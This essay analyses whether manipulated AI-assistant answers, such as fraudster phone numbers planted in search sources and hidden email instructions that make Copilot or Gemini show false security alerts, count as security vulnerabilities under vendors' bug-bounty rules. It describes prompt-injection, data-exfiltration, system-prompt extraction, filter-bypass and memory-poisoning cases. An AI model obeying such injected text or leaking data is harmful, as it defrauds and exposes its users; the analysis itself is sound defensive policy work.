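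Windows 7 opened more ways around User Account Control (UAC). According to Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, Microsoft wanted to show people fewer prompts, so it let some of its own programs gain administrator rights without one. Attackers learned to exploit those programs. A public collection lists 81 techniques for bypassing UAC, many of which work without alerting the user and so don't depend on the user's judgement.

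Administrator protection, Microsoft's intended replacement for UAC, still asks for the user's consent, and does so every time. It runs approved programs in a separate hidden account. In April 2026, Microsoft described the feature as a new security boundary in *Administrator protection* and promised to fix any reported security bugs, although it had temporarily withdrawn the feature. In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, spoofy (2025), a member of one of Microsoft's security teams, reported that it fully or partly blocked 78 of 79 known ways to bypass UAC.

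The change in classification also affected which flaws outsiders reported. Project Zero's researcher found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently in test versions of Administrator protection, and Microsoft fixed them all. One relied on a Windows quirk he had noticed years before. He couldn't find a practical use for it then, and "as UAC is not a security boundary there was no point reporting it".

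A protection can therefore depend on a person's consent and still be a boundary, but the promise here is only that no program will get administrator rights without asking. The researcher assumed in his tests that making the prompt appear did not count as a breach, and he expects malware to keep obtaining those rights by pushing users into accepting. He adds that the prompt may not accurately describe what the program is about to do. If a fraudster talks someone into clicking "yes", Windows treats the change as authorised. Similarly, if a phone asked its owner to confirm every paid text, an owner who believed in the parcel would confirm, and this would not count as a breach of the protection.

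Microsoft does promise to protect people from one kind of deception. Windows Hello lets a user sign in with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN instead of a password. It is among the features Microsoft commits to fixing, and its stated goal is that an attacker cannot "spoof, phish, or breach" the credential to impersonate the user. Phishing is social engineering, so Microsoft evidently thinks a security promise can cover some deception of users. It can make this promise because the credential is a cryptographic key held on the device. A deceived user can't read the key out to a caller, and the PIN alone won't work on another machine. Windows Hello therefore protects the credential even when the user believes the fraudster, whereas a consent prompt fails if the deceived user approves the request.

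Some false displays count as vulnerabilities too. For Windows, Microsoft rates a flaw "Important", its second-highest severity, if it lets an attacker imitate a part of the screen that people must rely on for a "trust decision". Microsoft defines this as any action the user takes believing that a particular person or system is presenting the information. Its examples include an address bar that shows the wrong web address for the open site, and a dialog box that names a different file from the one about to run.

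The Gemini demonstration, in which an outsider's warning appeared in the panel where Gemini's answers go, comes close to this description. In both of Microsoft's examples, however, the computer holds the true value as well as the false one, and an investigator can compare them. The Gemini panel displayed Gemini's actual output. There was no true warning to compare with the false one, so an investigator would have to work out why the model had written it.

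### Whether a boundary needs a promise

In the 2007 article, Russinovich defined a security boundary as "a wall through which code and data can't pass" unless a security policy authorises it. By his definition, a design that leaves any way through, however difficult, doesn't provide a boundary. Russinovich (2007), in *Malware Isolation and Security Boundaries*, a notice for a conference talk later that year, added that Microsoft could not claim to have built a secure enclosure unless it could guarantee that malware wouldn't escape by following a recipe. The benefits also had to far outweigh the harm of breaking people's existing programs.

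Taken literally, this standard would leave Windows with no boundaries, since Microsoft regularly repairs flaws in them. Russinovich answers that a way past a real boundary is a bug, because the designers meant to close it, whereas a way past UAC is part of the design. The older Microsoft page illustrates the same distinction with encryption. A product whose maker deliberately chose a weak 40-bit cipher has no vulnerability in this sense, even if the protection is inadequate, but a product with a 256-bit cipher has one if a programming error makes the cipher discard half its key.

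By this reasoning, a language model's ability to ignore a stranger's instructions is a defence-in-depth feature, however well it performs in tests. The model's designers know that the training behind this ability sometimes fails, and David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. A product built around such a model can still have boundaries, because its maker can place ordinary software between the model and the user to enforce a rule the model can't.

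The distinction between a bug and a design choice is convenient for the vendor because the vendor makes the design choices. Adam Shostack, author of a well-known textbook on threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system), objects to this in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*. He quotes the security engineer Crispin Cowan, who said that "security boundary" at Microsoft had in practice come to mean a trust boundary that the company had defended robustly for a long time. Shostack dislikes the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. He would prefer companies to commit to every boundary they define and publicly abandon any that prove to be no good. By his account, Microsoft abandoned UAC as a boundary before releasing it because an internal team had shown that nobody could defend it.

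A 2024 ProPublica investigation gives his worry some weight. Andrew Harris, who worked at Microsoft, had found that an intruder who got into a customer's own server could forge credentials for its cloud accounts and look like a legitimate employee. He says the company's response centre declined to act because it placed the security boundary at the server, which the intruder would already have crossed before reaching the cloud. Russian hackers later used this weakness in the SolarWinds attack to take data from several US federal agencies. Microsoft's president told Congress that the attackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service, which may have been true under the company's definition.

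Former employees told ProPublica that "security boundary" had no formal definition when Harris made his report, and that the response centre routinely used the phrase to turn reports away. Researchers made T-shirts with a blank space followed by "is not a security boundary". Russinovich had published his definition about ten years earlier, but the people who sorted the reports apparently did not have to follow it. Microsoft didn't dispute the findings, and said its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. The criteria it published in 2018 have at least made its refusals easier to predict and challenge.

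Part of this disagreement is about the word "boundary". In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack remarks that people use it informally for a conceptual place, for the policy that ought to apply there, and for the technical system that enforces the policy. The place can exist without the policy or the system. An email's sender and its reader have different interests whether or not Google has written a policy about them, and no company can change this by declining a bug report. But only the company can promise repairs. If a security boundary requires that promise, a vendor can decide that its assistant's advice isn't one by refusing to make the promise. It is more useful to ask which promises about advice a vendor could make and keep.

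### Testing four kinds of advice

Together these accounts suggest four conditions for a security boundary in the full sense:

1. There are identifiable parties whom the system trusts to different degrees.
2. A policy states what may pass between them.
3. An investigator can establish whether a particular case broke the policy.
4. The vendor has committed itself to repairing violations.

Regehr, in *Trust Boundaries in Software Systems*, places a trust boundary wherever a system's designers or owners trust the code, data or people on one side of an interface more than those on the other. The parties are easy to name when an assistant summarises an unexpected email for its user. The sender is clearly on the less trusted side, whether the advice in the email is a phone number, a shell command (text the user pastes into a command window to make the computer do something), a product recommendation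 or a medical opinion.

Web search makes the parties harder to separate. The airline and the fraudster both reach the assistant through web pages, and the assistant's maker vetted neither. To trust one more than the other, the assistant has to know which site belongs to the airline. That question has an answer because the airline owns its phone number, but nobody owns a medical opinion. A manufacturer is an authority on the price of its own kettle, but it is the least trustworthy source on whether that kettle is the best one to buy.

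A vendor could promise repairs for any of these four kinds of advice. The value of that promise depends on whether anyone can write the policy and check a case against it, and the four kinds differ a good deal in how feasible that is.

The phone number case does best. A vendor could adopt the rule that its assistant may present a number as a company's own only if the company publishes it. An investigator could then check the company's pages for the number. This takes some care when a company has several genuine numbers, as in Seer Interactive's test, but the investigator doesn't have to find out who answers the phone or what they want. Because the rule concerns where the number came from, the false Emirates number would fail it even if the fraudster gave good service.

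A shell command is equally exact, and an investigator can run it on an isolated machine to see what it does. Setting a policy is harder because whether a command is correct depends on what the user wants. A command that deletes a folder is correct if the user wants the folder gone, but disastrous if they were trying to copy it. The vendor also cannot simply forbid commands that download and run a program, since makers of legitimate software often tell people to install it that way. It could restrict the addresses from which suggested commands may download. Compliance with that rule can be checked, but the rule would not stop a harmful command that uses only what is already on the machine.

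Product recommendations have no agreed correct answer, so Podqi had to decide for itself which shops to call risky. A vendor might instead try a policy that no outsider's instruction may change what the assistant recommends. An investigator could test this by asking the assistant the same question many times, with and without the suspect text, and comparing the answers. The test would work quite well for the memories that marketers planted through "Summarize with AI" buttons. It works poorly for a page that only makes claims, because an honest review should also change the recommendation. The web address of a brand's official shop is an easier case because, like a phone number, it has a correct answer.

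Medical opinions are the hardest advice to check. The right answer depends on facts about the patient that the assistant may not have, and competent doctors can disagree even when they know those facts. Patients may get worse after following good advice, and harm from bad advice may not appear for years. Even an investigator who knew that a fraudster had influenced the answer couldn't always tell whether it was wrong. An opinion can still include a checkable fact, such as the maximum daily dose printed in a medicine's approved leaflet.

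"Never give harmful advice" doesn't work as a security boundary, though many users would like that promise. It doesn't define which advice may pass. A genuine charity appeal and the fake parcel notice can both lead to the same advice, "Text this word to this number". An investigator also has no reliable way to check for violations, since the harm depends on what the user did next and what would have happened otherwise. The rule would also count every honest mistake as a security breach, so an out-of-date number copied from a directory would be treated the same as one planted by a criminal. A company can adopt the rule as an aim and measure its progress, which is roughly how Microsoft treats its defence-in-depth features, but it can't sensibly promise to fix every violation.

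The rule about phone numbers avoids these problems because it covers much less. It would not stop a fraudster from planting an email address or a link to a fake shop, and the vendor would still need a dependable way to enforce it. But a rule can be narrow and still be a security boundary. The kernel boundary protects only the kernel, and Microsoft lists nine other boundaries to protect other things.

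## How AI companies classify reports of manipulated answers

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish rules for people who report flaws in their AI products. None of those rules contains a promise that the company's assistant will present a phone number as an airline's own only if the airline publishes that number.

Some of the rules are severity tables, which rank flaws by how serious the company considers them. Others set the scope of a bug bounty. A company can fix a flaw that it wouldn't pay for, so a refused bounty doesn't prove neglect. The classification still matters because it determines which team receives a report and whether anyone has committed to fixing the problem.

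### Microsoft: what the attacker obtains

Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to its severity ratings in August 2023. In a later version of the ratings, Microsoft rates prompt injection by its result. The flaw is "Critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. It is "Important" if the user has to click on something first. An injection that only lets the attacker influence the assistant's output gets no severity rating. Microsoft treats it as a content-related issue, which it assesses separately and marks only as in or out of scope for investigation.

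Suppose the fake parcel message from the shortcode example contains a hidden instruction. If the assistant has permission to send texts and obeys, the attacker has made it act in the user's name, and Microsoft would probably rate the flaw Important or Critical. If the assistant instead tells the user to send the text, and the user does, the attacker has only influenced the output. The hidden instruction, the model's mistake and the charge on the phone bill are the same in both cases.

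Microsoft's list of content issues includes hate speech, self-harm and help with weapons. The entry closest to a planted phone number is "Information Integrity", which covers false or misleading content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". A fraudster intends to deceive, but the wording seems aimed more at propaganda than at phone scams. Microsoft adds that the list is not exhaustive and that it welcomes reports about harm to society. It might well investigate a planted number, but without a rating to show how urgent the repair was.

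AI companies treat reports of stolen data very differently from reports of manipulated answers. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. The attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot read the email along with the user's private files and put confidential information in the web address of an image. The user's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, fixed it and gave it a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known software flaws.

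EchoLeak involved no advice, so it is only at one end of the scale. In January 2026, Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso reported a more revealing case, an attack on Copilot that closely resembled the Gemini email demonstration. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes an ordinary-looking email with hidden text that made Copilot end its summary with a false security alert and a link. In some tests, Copilot also looked up the user's recent messages in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and built them into the link, so that a click could send them to the attacker. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days, finished distributing its patches on 11 March and published a CVE the next day.

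The official entry, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes a flaw that lets an attacker inject commands and "disclose information over a network". It does not mention the false alert, which takes up most of Permiso's article. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133 — M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists Microsoft's rating of the flaw as Important, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity, which measures how far an attacker can alter data. This does not prove that Microsoft would have rejected a report of a false alert that leaked nothing, but under Microsoft's own table, such an alert would have had no severity.

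### The dispute over John Russell's reports

In the same month, a security engineer named John Russell published four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne, a security firm, Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to make Copilot reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its maker. He also got forbidden file types past the upload filter by re-encoding the files as plain text, and ran commands in the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes code. Microsoft replied that the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody access to data or powers they shouldn't have. HackingPassion, a security blog, quotes Microsoft's conclusion that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

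Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, so Copilot's behaviour could not be an unavoidable limit of language models. Claude's refusals do suggest that Microsoft could have done better, but they don't show that Copilot had a vulnerability in Microsoft's sense. Extracting Copilot's instructions in one's own session doesn't harm another user, and the commands Russell ran stayed inside an environment built to contain them.

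Microsoft's "own session" reason is much weaker when an attacker controls the advice. The false warning in an email summary also appears in one user's session, but someone other than the user wrote it. A rule based only on where the effect occurs would not distinguish a user who tricks their own assistant from an attacker who tricks someone else's.

Microsoft did fix another Copilot flaw that month. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a web link with a malicious request already filled in, which took over the user's existing session. HackingPassion lists recently opened files and past conversations among the data it could expose. Marketers had used similar links, behind their "Summarize with AI" buttons, to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Reprompt was so clearly a security flaw because it exposed users' data.

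### Google: phishing, content and abuse

Google published its first criteria for AI reports in October 2023 as an extension of an existing bounty, and these already excluded several kinds of bad output (Google, 2023). In October 2025 it moved AI reports into a separate programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the programme covers Search, Gemini and Workspace, the products involved in most of the recorded cases, and that its qualifying categories include "phishing enablement". That category seems to fit the Gemini email summary case.

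Google defines this category more narrowly than its name suggests. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains that the attacker must inject HTML, the code used to build web pages, into a Google-branded site. The injection must persist and reach other users, the page must lack a warning that the content comes from users, and Google must find the attack convincing. For example, an attacker might put a false login form on a genuine Google page.

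The Gemini demonstration fails this test because the attacker supplied words rather than code, and because each email affected only the people who received it. A false Emirates number in AI Overviews comes closer to passing. It can reach many users, it appears on a Google page, and Alex Rivlin evidently found his false number convincing, but it is still words. The distinction makes engineering sense because Google's pages should never run a stranger's code, so any instance is an error that a programmer can find and correct, whereas AI Overviews are meant to use strangers' statements.

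Even a report that qualifies for a reward earns comparatively little. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for phishing enablement, compared with $15,000 for extracting sensitive data and $20,000 for "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes the assistant change a victim's account or data.

Google excludes complaints about misleading content from the programme and sends them to the feedback buttons inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, write that these buttons record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. The programme also excludes prompt injection alone, but an injection that leads to stolen data qualifies because of the theft.

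Google also has an older category, abuse risk, that fits some of these cases better. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* (March 2025 version) define an abuse risk as a feature that causes unforeseen harm to users or the platform when someone uses it in an unforeseen way. Google often wants to keep the feature, so the remedy is to add protections against large-scale exploitation rather than to close a loophole, as with a security vulnerability. For example, an app might let people look up which of their contacts use it, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use this feature to compile an enormous list of targets.

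Another of Google's examples closely resembles source poisoning. A way to change a business's Google Maps rating by submitting masses of fake reviews without Google's systems noticing qualifies as an abuse risk, but a report that one business seems to have fake ratings doesn't. By the same reasoning, a reliable technique for getting false phone numbers into AI Overviews would qualify, while a single false number for Lufthansa would not. The reward also depends on probability and impact, ranging from $100 for some minor cases to $13,337 for a likely attack with a high impact. Google counts financial loss and the number of people at risk towards the impact, and also considers how likely the victim is to notice, so planted phone numbers would rate fairly high.

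The same rules covered prompt injections into AI tools whose response "is used to make decisions that directly affect victim users". Google may have meant automated decisions, but a traveller who dials a phone number from the response has also made a decision based on it. The rules excluded misleading or incorrect content that people generate "in your own session", a description that fits a jailbreak better than a planted phone number. Google moved AI-related abuse to the new programme in October 2025 to make the scope clearer, but the result is odd. Google treats flooding Maps with fake reviews as abuse, but it treats flooding the web with fake phone numbers until AI Overviews repeats them as a content issue.

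### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI runs two bounties. In 2024, the rules of its security bounty excluded issues with the content of a model's responses unless they had a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of one of OpenAI's services. The company explained that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form.

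OpenAI's safety bounty, launched on 25 March 2026, accepts reports of risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). These include third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $7,500 for serious problems that researchers can reproduce consistently.

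A false airline number doesn't fit the category for agents, because ChatGPT only answers a question and the user makes the call. OpenAI may accept other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The path from a fraudster's number to a fraudulent card charge is direct enough. Whether a discrete remedy exists depends on what counts as the flaw. Blocking one number is discrete, but the fraudster can get another. Requiring every customer service number to match the company's own website would be a more lasting remedy but a much larger project. Of the four companies' published rules, this clause is the most obvious opening for a report about harmful advice.

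Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 limits the programme to the company's infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations and social engineering (including phishing) are out of scope. The company gives an email address for reporting safety problems with its models. It also has a separate bounty for model safety, which researchers must apply to join, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

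Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands, and Anthropic's policy accepts reports of ways to bypass that request. If an attacker makes Claude Code run a harmful command without asking, Anthropic treats the flaw as a vulnerability. But if an attacker makes Claude recommend the same command and the user pastes it in, the report concerns the model's response and falls outside the programme. Microsoft defined vulnerabilities more narrowly for User Account Control, since it did not count even a silent bypass of the consent prompt as one.

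### A different answer from 0DIN

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, gave the Gemini demonstration a social-impact score of "Moderate", a level it uses for possible misinformation or "low-stakes safety risks". Figueroa explains that an attacker could spread the attack through bulk spam but would still need the user to act. The score measures harm to society and is not comparable with Microsoft's severity ratings. It seems low for an attack designed to obtain passwords, although it is fair to rank it below an attack that works without the victim's cooperation.

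0DIN's *Program Scope*, however, lists "Content Manipulation" under "Model Security Boundaries" and offers $5,000 for it, twice the reward for escaping the environment in which a model runs code. Content manipulation means putting harmful or misleading material into the data a model reads or produces. 0DIN's *Prompt Injection* also labels the technique a "Security boundary". Mozilla, which runs 0DIN, might therefore pay a researcher for a report that Google or Microsoft classes as a content issue.

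This shows that a bounty programme can include manipulated answers, but 0DIN is in an easier position than the companies because it pays for information about other people's models and doesn't have to repair them. When 0DIN calls content manipulation a boundary, it means something worth attacking, and doesn't imply a promise of repair as Microsoft does when it uses the word. 0DIN's severity rating for content manipulation also starts at high, but this assumes that the attacker can inject the misleading data "predictably". A fraudster who plants a number on a thousand pages and waits might not meet that condition.

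### What the companies told the Dark Sourcery researchers

Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, who found the campaign against 374 brands, tested these rules by taking documented cases to Google, OpenAI and some of the impersonated companies. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reports that the campaign, known as Dark Sourcery, planted email addresses and links as well as phone numbers.

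According to Globes, Google replied that misleading information generated by AI was "out of scope" for its bounty. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a language model's responses vary from one query to the next. Most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted said that nobody had breached their internal systems, so the problem was outside their control and not their responsibility. This account comes from the researchers, and Globes quotes no comment from the companies. Globes also doesn't say which of OpenAI's two bounties received the report.

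Google's answer follows from its published rules, so the researchers could have predicted it, even if the rules themselves are open to objection. The impersonated companies are also partly right, since Lufthansa can't edit what ChatGPT tells people. Their argument about breached systems is less persuasive, because a company can be harmed by fraud in its name, and help stop it, even if nobody has broken into its network. OpenAI's answer, "not reproducible," casts doubt on whether OpenAI can find the problem at all, whereas the other answers place the problem in a different category.

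### How often a bad answer has to appear

This reflects a real difficulty in reproducing reported behaviour, which Brown and Jaycox (2024) describe from inside Google in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Even with a well-written report and a clear video, staff sometimes can't reproduce the problem. Closely related models respond differently, and a change in training can make a problem vanish and later return. The same input may also produce different answers under identical conditions. Staff who see nothing wrong can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem "just happens about once every hundred times".

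An investigator can fail to reproduce a manipulated answer even when the report is genuine. Suppose that 4% of an assistant's answers to a certain question contain a fraudster's number, and that attempts are independent. The chance that 20 attempts all produce harmless answers is 0.96^20, or about 44%. An investigator who dismissed reports after 20 harmless answers would therefore dismiss nearly half of the genuine reports like this one. If users asked the question a million times, about 40,000 of the answers would contain the fraudster's number.

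The 4% figure is invented but plausible. Landymore reports that Podqi found risky shops in 4% of Gemini's answers, although not all of those answers resulted from an attack.

An investigator can find a rare bad answer by repeating the question. If 4% of answers are bad, 74 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At the 1% rate that Brown and Jaycox mention, it takes 299 attempts. That would be tedious by hand, but a company that owns the model can automate it cheaply.

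This arithmetic is weakest in assuming that the attempts are independent. An average of 4% over many questions could mean that a few questions nearly always produce a false number and the rest never do. In that case, the investigator needs the researcher's exact question, and perhaps the same location and model version, more than many attempts. For the riskiest kinds of question in Podqi's test, the share was 16%, and at that rate 20 independent attempts would reveal at least one bad answer 97% of the time.

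OpenAI's argument about reproduction is stronger for checking whether a repair has worked than for establishing that a report is true. To establish that a report is true, an investigator can use other evidence that doesn't change between attempts, such as a saved answer, the planted page it drew on and the airline's own list of numbers. The company's logs might even contain the original conversation. But there is no good substitute for repeated testing when checking a repair. In the example, 20 clean answers in a row would occur 44% of the time even if the repair had done nothing.

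The attack in Permiso's report also produced inconsistent results. Outlook's summary button sometimes refused to process the suspicious email and sometimes produced a normal summary. Copilot in Teams was the most compliant, and a longer, more natural email could change the result. Permiso supplied further test cases during a call with Microsoft, which confirmed the next day that it had reproduced the behaviour. A company that wants to investigate an attack can evidently do so even when the results are inconsistent.

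OpenAI's threshold of a 50% success rate for hijacking agents makes reports easier to check, since an attack that works half the time will succeed at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker who sends a million emails doesn't need half of them to work.

Google's rules also make source poisoning harder to study. In its general bounty rules, Google asks researchers not to use "black hat SEO techniques", meaning deceptive methods of raising a page's position in search results. The rule is reasonable because it discourages researchers from filling the web with pages of false phone numbers, but planting such pages is how the attack works. Researchers who follow the rule can document what criminals have already done, but can't easily run a controlled experiment to measure how reliably the technique succeeds.

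### Why companies prefer another channel

The companies exclude manipulated answers from their bounties mainly because a bounty pays for a particular flaw that somebody can then fix. Kotsovinos and Flynn expect content problems to need long-term training across the whole model, and OpenAI gives much the same reason in its security rules. Brown and Jaycox add that it is hard to tell when two jailbreak reports describe the same flaw, which Google must decide because it pays the first person to report one. A model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and Google may never be able to eliminate them.

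Planted phone numbers would cause similar problems. It isn't clear whether false numbers for 374 brands count as one flaw or 374, and a bounty for each number could reward people for planting numbers and then reporting them. These are good reasons not to pay for each bad answer, but weaker reasons not to pay for a technique, as Google does for fake reviews on Maps.

They are also weaker for hidden instructions than for false facts. Microsoft traced Permiso's attack partly to how certain programs displayed content and handled links, and completed its patches in under seven weeks. So at least one manipulated summary had a fairly self-contained fix, perhaps because there was a link to act on. Permiso doesn't report whether a false alert containing only a phone number would still get through.

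AI reports in general can be worth a company's time. In the first year of Google's AI bounty, researchers sent in more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Brown and Jaycox say this is similar to the rate across Google's other bounties. The programme already excluded jailbreaks and much other bad content, so the figure can't show how useful reports of those problems would be.

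A company can filter its sources, retrain its model or remove a false number without calling this security work. Lasker therefore overstates the importance of the label in arguing that consumers will remain "completely unprotected" as long as the large companies refuse to recognise AI disinformation as a security vulnerability.

The label affects what the person reporting the problem can expect. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days, and OpenAI promises under its security bounty to repair confirmed vulnerabilities "in a timely manner". Neither company makes a comparable promise in those rules about reports on what its models say. Google's feedback buttons have another weakness, because they depend on users knowing that an answer was wrong, and some people who called the Dark Sourcery numbers may never find out.

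## Does the user's decision to act make it social engineering?

Microsoft's and Anthropic's rules for security reports both draw the line just before the user's own act. The argument for drawing it there has three premises:

1. Nobody loses anything until the user calls, texts or pays.
2. The user is free to check the advice first.
3. Harm that passes through a free and checkable decision comes from deceiving a person, not from a failure of the system.

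If all three hold, attacker-controlled advice is social engineering, and the assistant's maker has no security failure to repair.

The history of search supports this view. Fraudsters got false customer service numbers into ordinary search results for years before AI summaries existed, and people called them. This was usually described as fraud, not a breach of Google's security, because the search engine had found and shown a page and the caller had then believed the fraudster. It isn't obvious why the same fraud should count as a software flaw when an assistant finds the page and repeats the number.

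The argument also rests on the user's independence. One adult texts a shortcode to give to charity, another to vote in a television contest, and a third because a fraudster has lied about a parcel that doesn't exist. The texts look alike, and the assistant's maker doesn't see them. If the maker were responsible for all such decisions, it would have to supervise them, which few users would welcome. Everyone who publishes information is in a similar position, since publishers of timetables and newspapers can't control what readers do with them.

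### Clicks that the victim makes

The first premise is true of nearly all the recorded cases, but browser makers routinely fix flaws that do no harm until the victim acts. The best-known kind is clickjacking. A malicious page loads a sensitive button from another site, such as one that switches on the webcam. It makes the button transparent and places it over something harmless, perhaps the "play" symbol on a video. A user who clicks to play the video unknowingly switches on the webcam.

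In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012) built several attacks of this type, which succeeded in 43% to 98% of attempts. They traced the problem to users seeing a sensitive control out of context or not seeing it at all. The victim does the clicking in every case, but nobody treats that as a reason not to fix the browser.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, still fixes such flaws. An attacker could use one of them to trick a user into leaking saved payment card details to a malicious page, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-5267* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. The history in NVD's *CVE-2026-0887* (2026) shows that the US cybersecurity agency first scored another flaw, in Firefox's PDF viewer, as needing no action from the user, then corrected the score to show that the user has to act. Under the standard formula, that correction lowers the severity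 from 5.3 to 4.3 out of 10, but the flaw remains in the database.

Under the *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, an attack that needs unusual behaviour from the user normally drops by one severity level. A report generally stops counting as a security bug only if it depends on something "a user would not realistically be convinced to perform". Needing the user to ring an airline's number would not disqualify a report, because a person who asks for the number usually means to ring it.

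The comparison with clickjacking is imperfect, because a clickjacking victim doesn't know what he is clicking. The person who texts the shortcode knows that he is sending a text and to which number, but is mistaken about the parcel. Huang and colleagues treat social engineering as a separate method and compare clickjacking with it. A browser can also detect clickjacking by comparing what is on the screen with where the click lands, whereas a phone has no record of whether a parcel exists.

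Other browser flaws are more like bad advice. Firefox has a setting that refuses unencrypted connections unless the user grants an exception. The page asking for that exception once lacked a short delay before its button worked, so an attacker might have used careful timing to get the user to click it. Mozilla treated the missing delay as a vulnerability, which the security company Intruder lists with a score of 4.3. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* similarly advises developers not to preselect the "accept" button, because a malicious page can get someone to press Enter repeatedly and then trigger the dialog. In both cases, the browser's makers try to stop attackers from manipulating how the user gives consent.

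The same guidance covers spoofing, in which a web page imitates part of the browser. The user knows which button he is pressing but is wrong about who is asking him to press it. Chromium takes spoofing seriously because many of its protections rely on users' ability to tell the browser's own controls from a web page's content. Spoofing resembles the false warning in Gemini's summary panel more than clickjacking does.

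None of this makes bad advice a security flaw, but it does mean that we can't settle the question just by pointing out that the user had to act. The argument depends on what the user could have known before acting.

### How often people check

Someone who gets a phone number from an assistant can usually check it on the company's own website. The second premise is therefore true of what people are free to do, but they seldom check.

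Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* has the best data on everyday behaviour. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, with their agreement, in March 2025 and collected 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

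The 1% figure is an imperfect measure of carelessness, because many searches have nothing at stake, and someone who went straight to the airline's site without using a link on the page would count as having left Google. The gap between 8% and 15% may also partly reflect differences in the searches, since summaries appear more often for long queries and questions. Pew collected the summaries some weeks after the original searches, so they may have differed from the ones people saw. Still, a protection that relied on readers opening the sources would have reached almost no one.

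People open few sources even when their task is to check an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. They hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references for each assistant, and were mostly satisfied with the answers. Twelve students are too few for a precise figure, but the result agrees with Pew's.

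*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports a larger experiment on who checks a chatbot's answers. Its 199 participants each saw six factual questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy and could click a button below the chatbot to search the web for the question. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

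People who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to check other sources. Most participants had a fixed habit of checking or not checking, and whether the answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference. This is a problem for the second premise, that users check when something seems off.

Checking also helped less than one might expect. Visiting more web pages did not predict better accuracy. Consulting another AI source did, but the benefit was clear only when the chatbot's first answer had been correct. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict, so their result probably understates the value of looking up an airline's number on the airline's own site. The result may hold when someone searches the open web for a number that fraudsters have planted on hundreds of pages.

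Some users question an assistant's answer by asking the assistant again. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. Among the replies to a claim or recommendation that someone could check, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. That is far above Pew's 1% and suggests that users are not simply passive. But a person who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that may have read the fraudster's page. The assistants referred to some outside authority, such as research or experts, in 31.9% of these answers and gave a web address in 1.33%.

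The researchers could study an answer only if the user replied to it, so their data also leave out the people who matter most here, such as someone who gets a phone number, closes the assistant and calls.

The little direct evidence available suggests that people often follow deliberately bad advice. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help. After three tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a model trained to give harmful security advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants resisted most when the advice contradicted something they already knew. They had no internet access, so the study measured whether they noticed the bad advice, not whether they would have looked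 it up. The attacker also had more control than in the airline scams, because it controlled the model itself.

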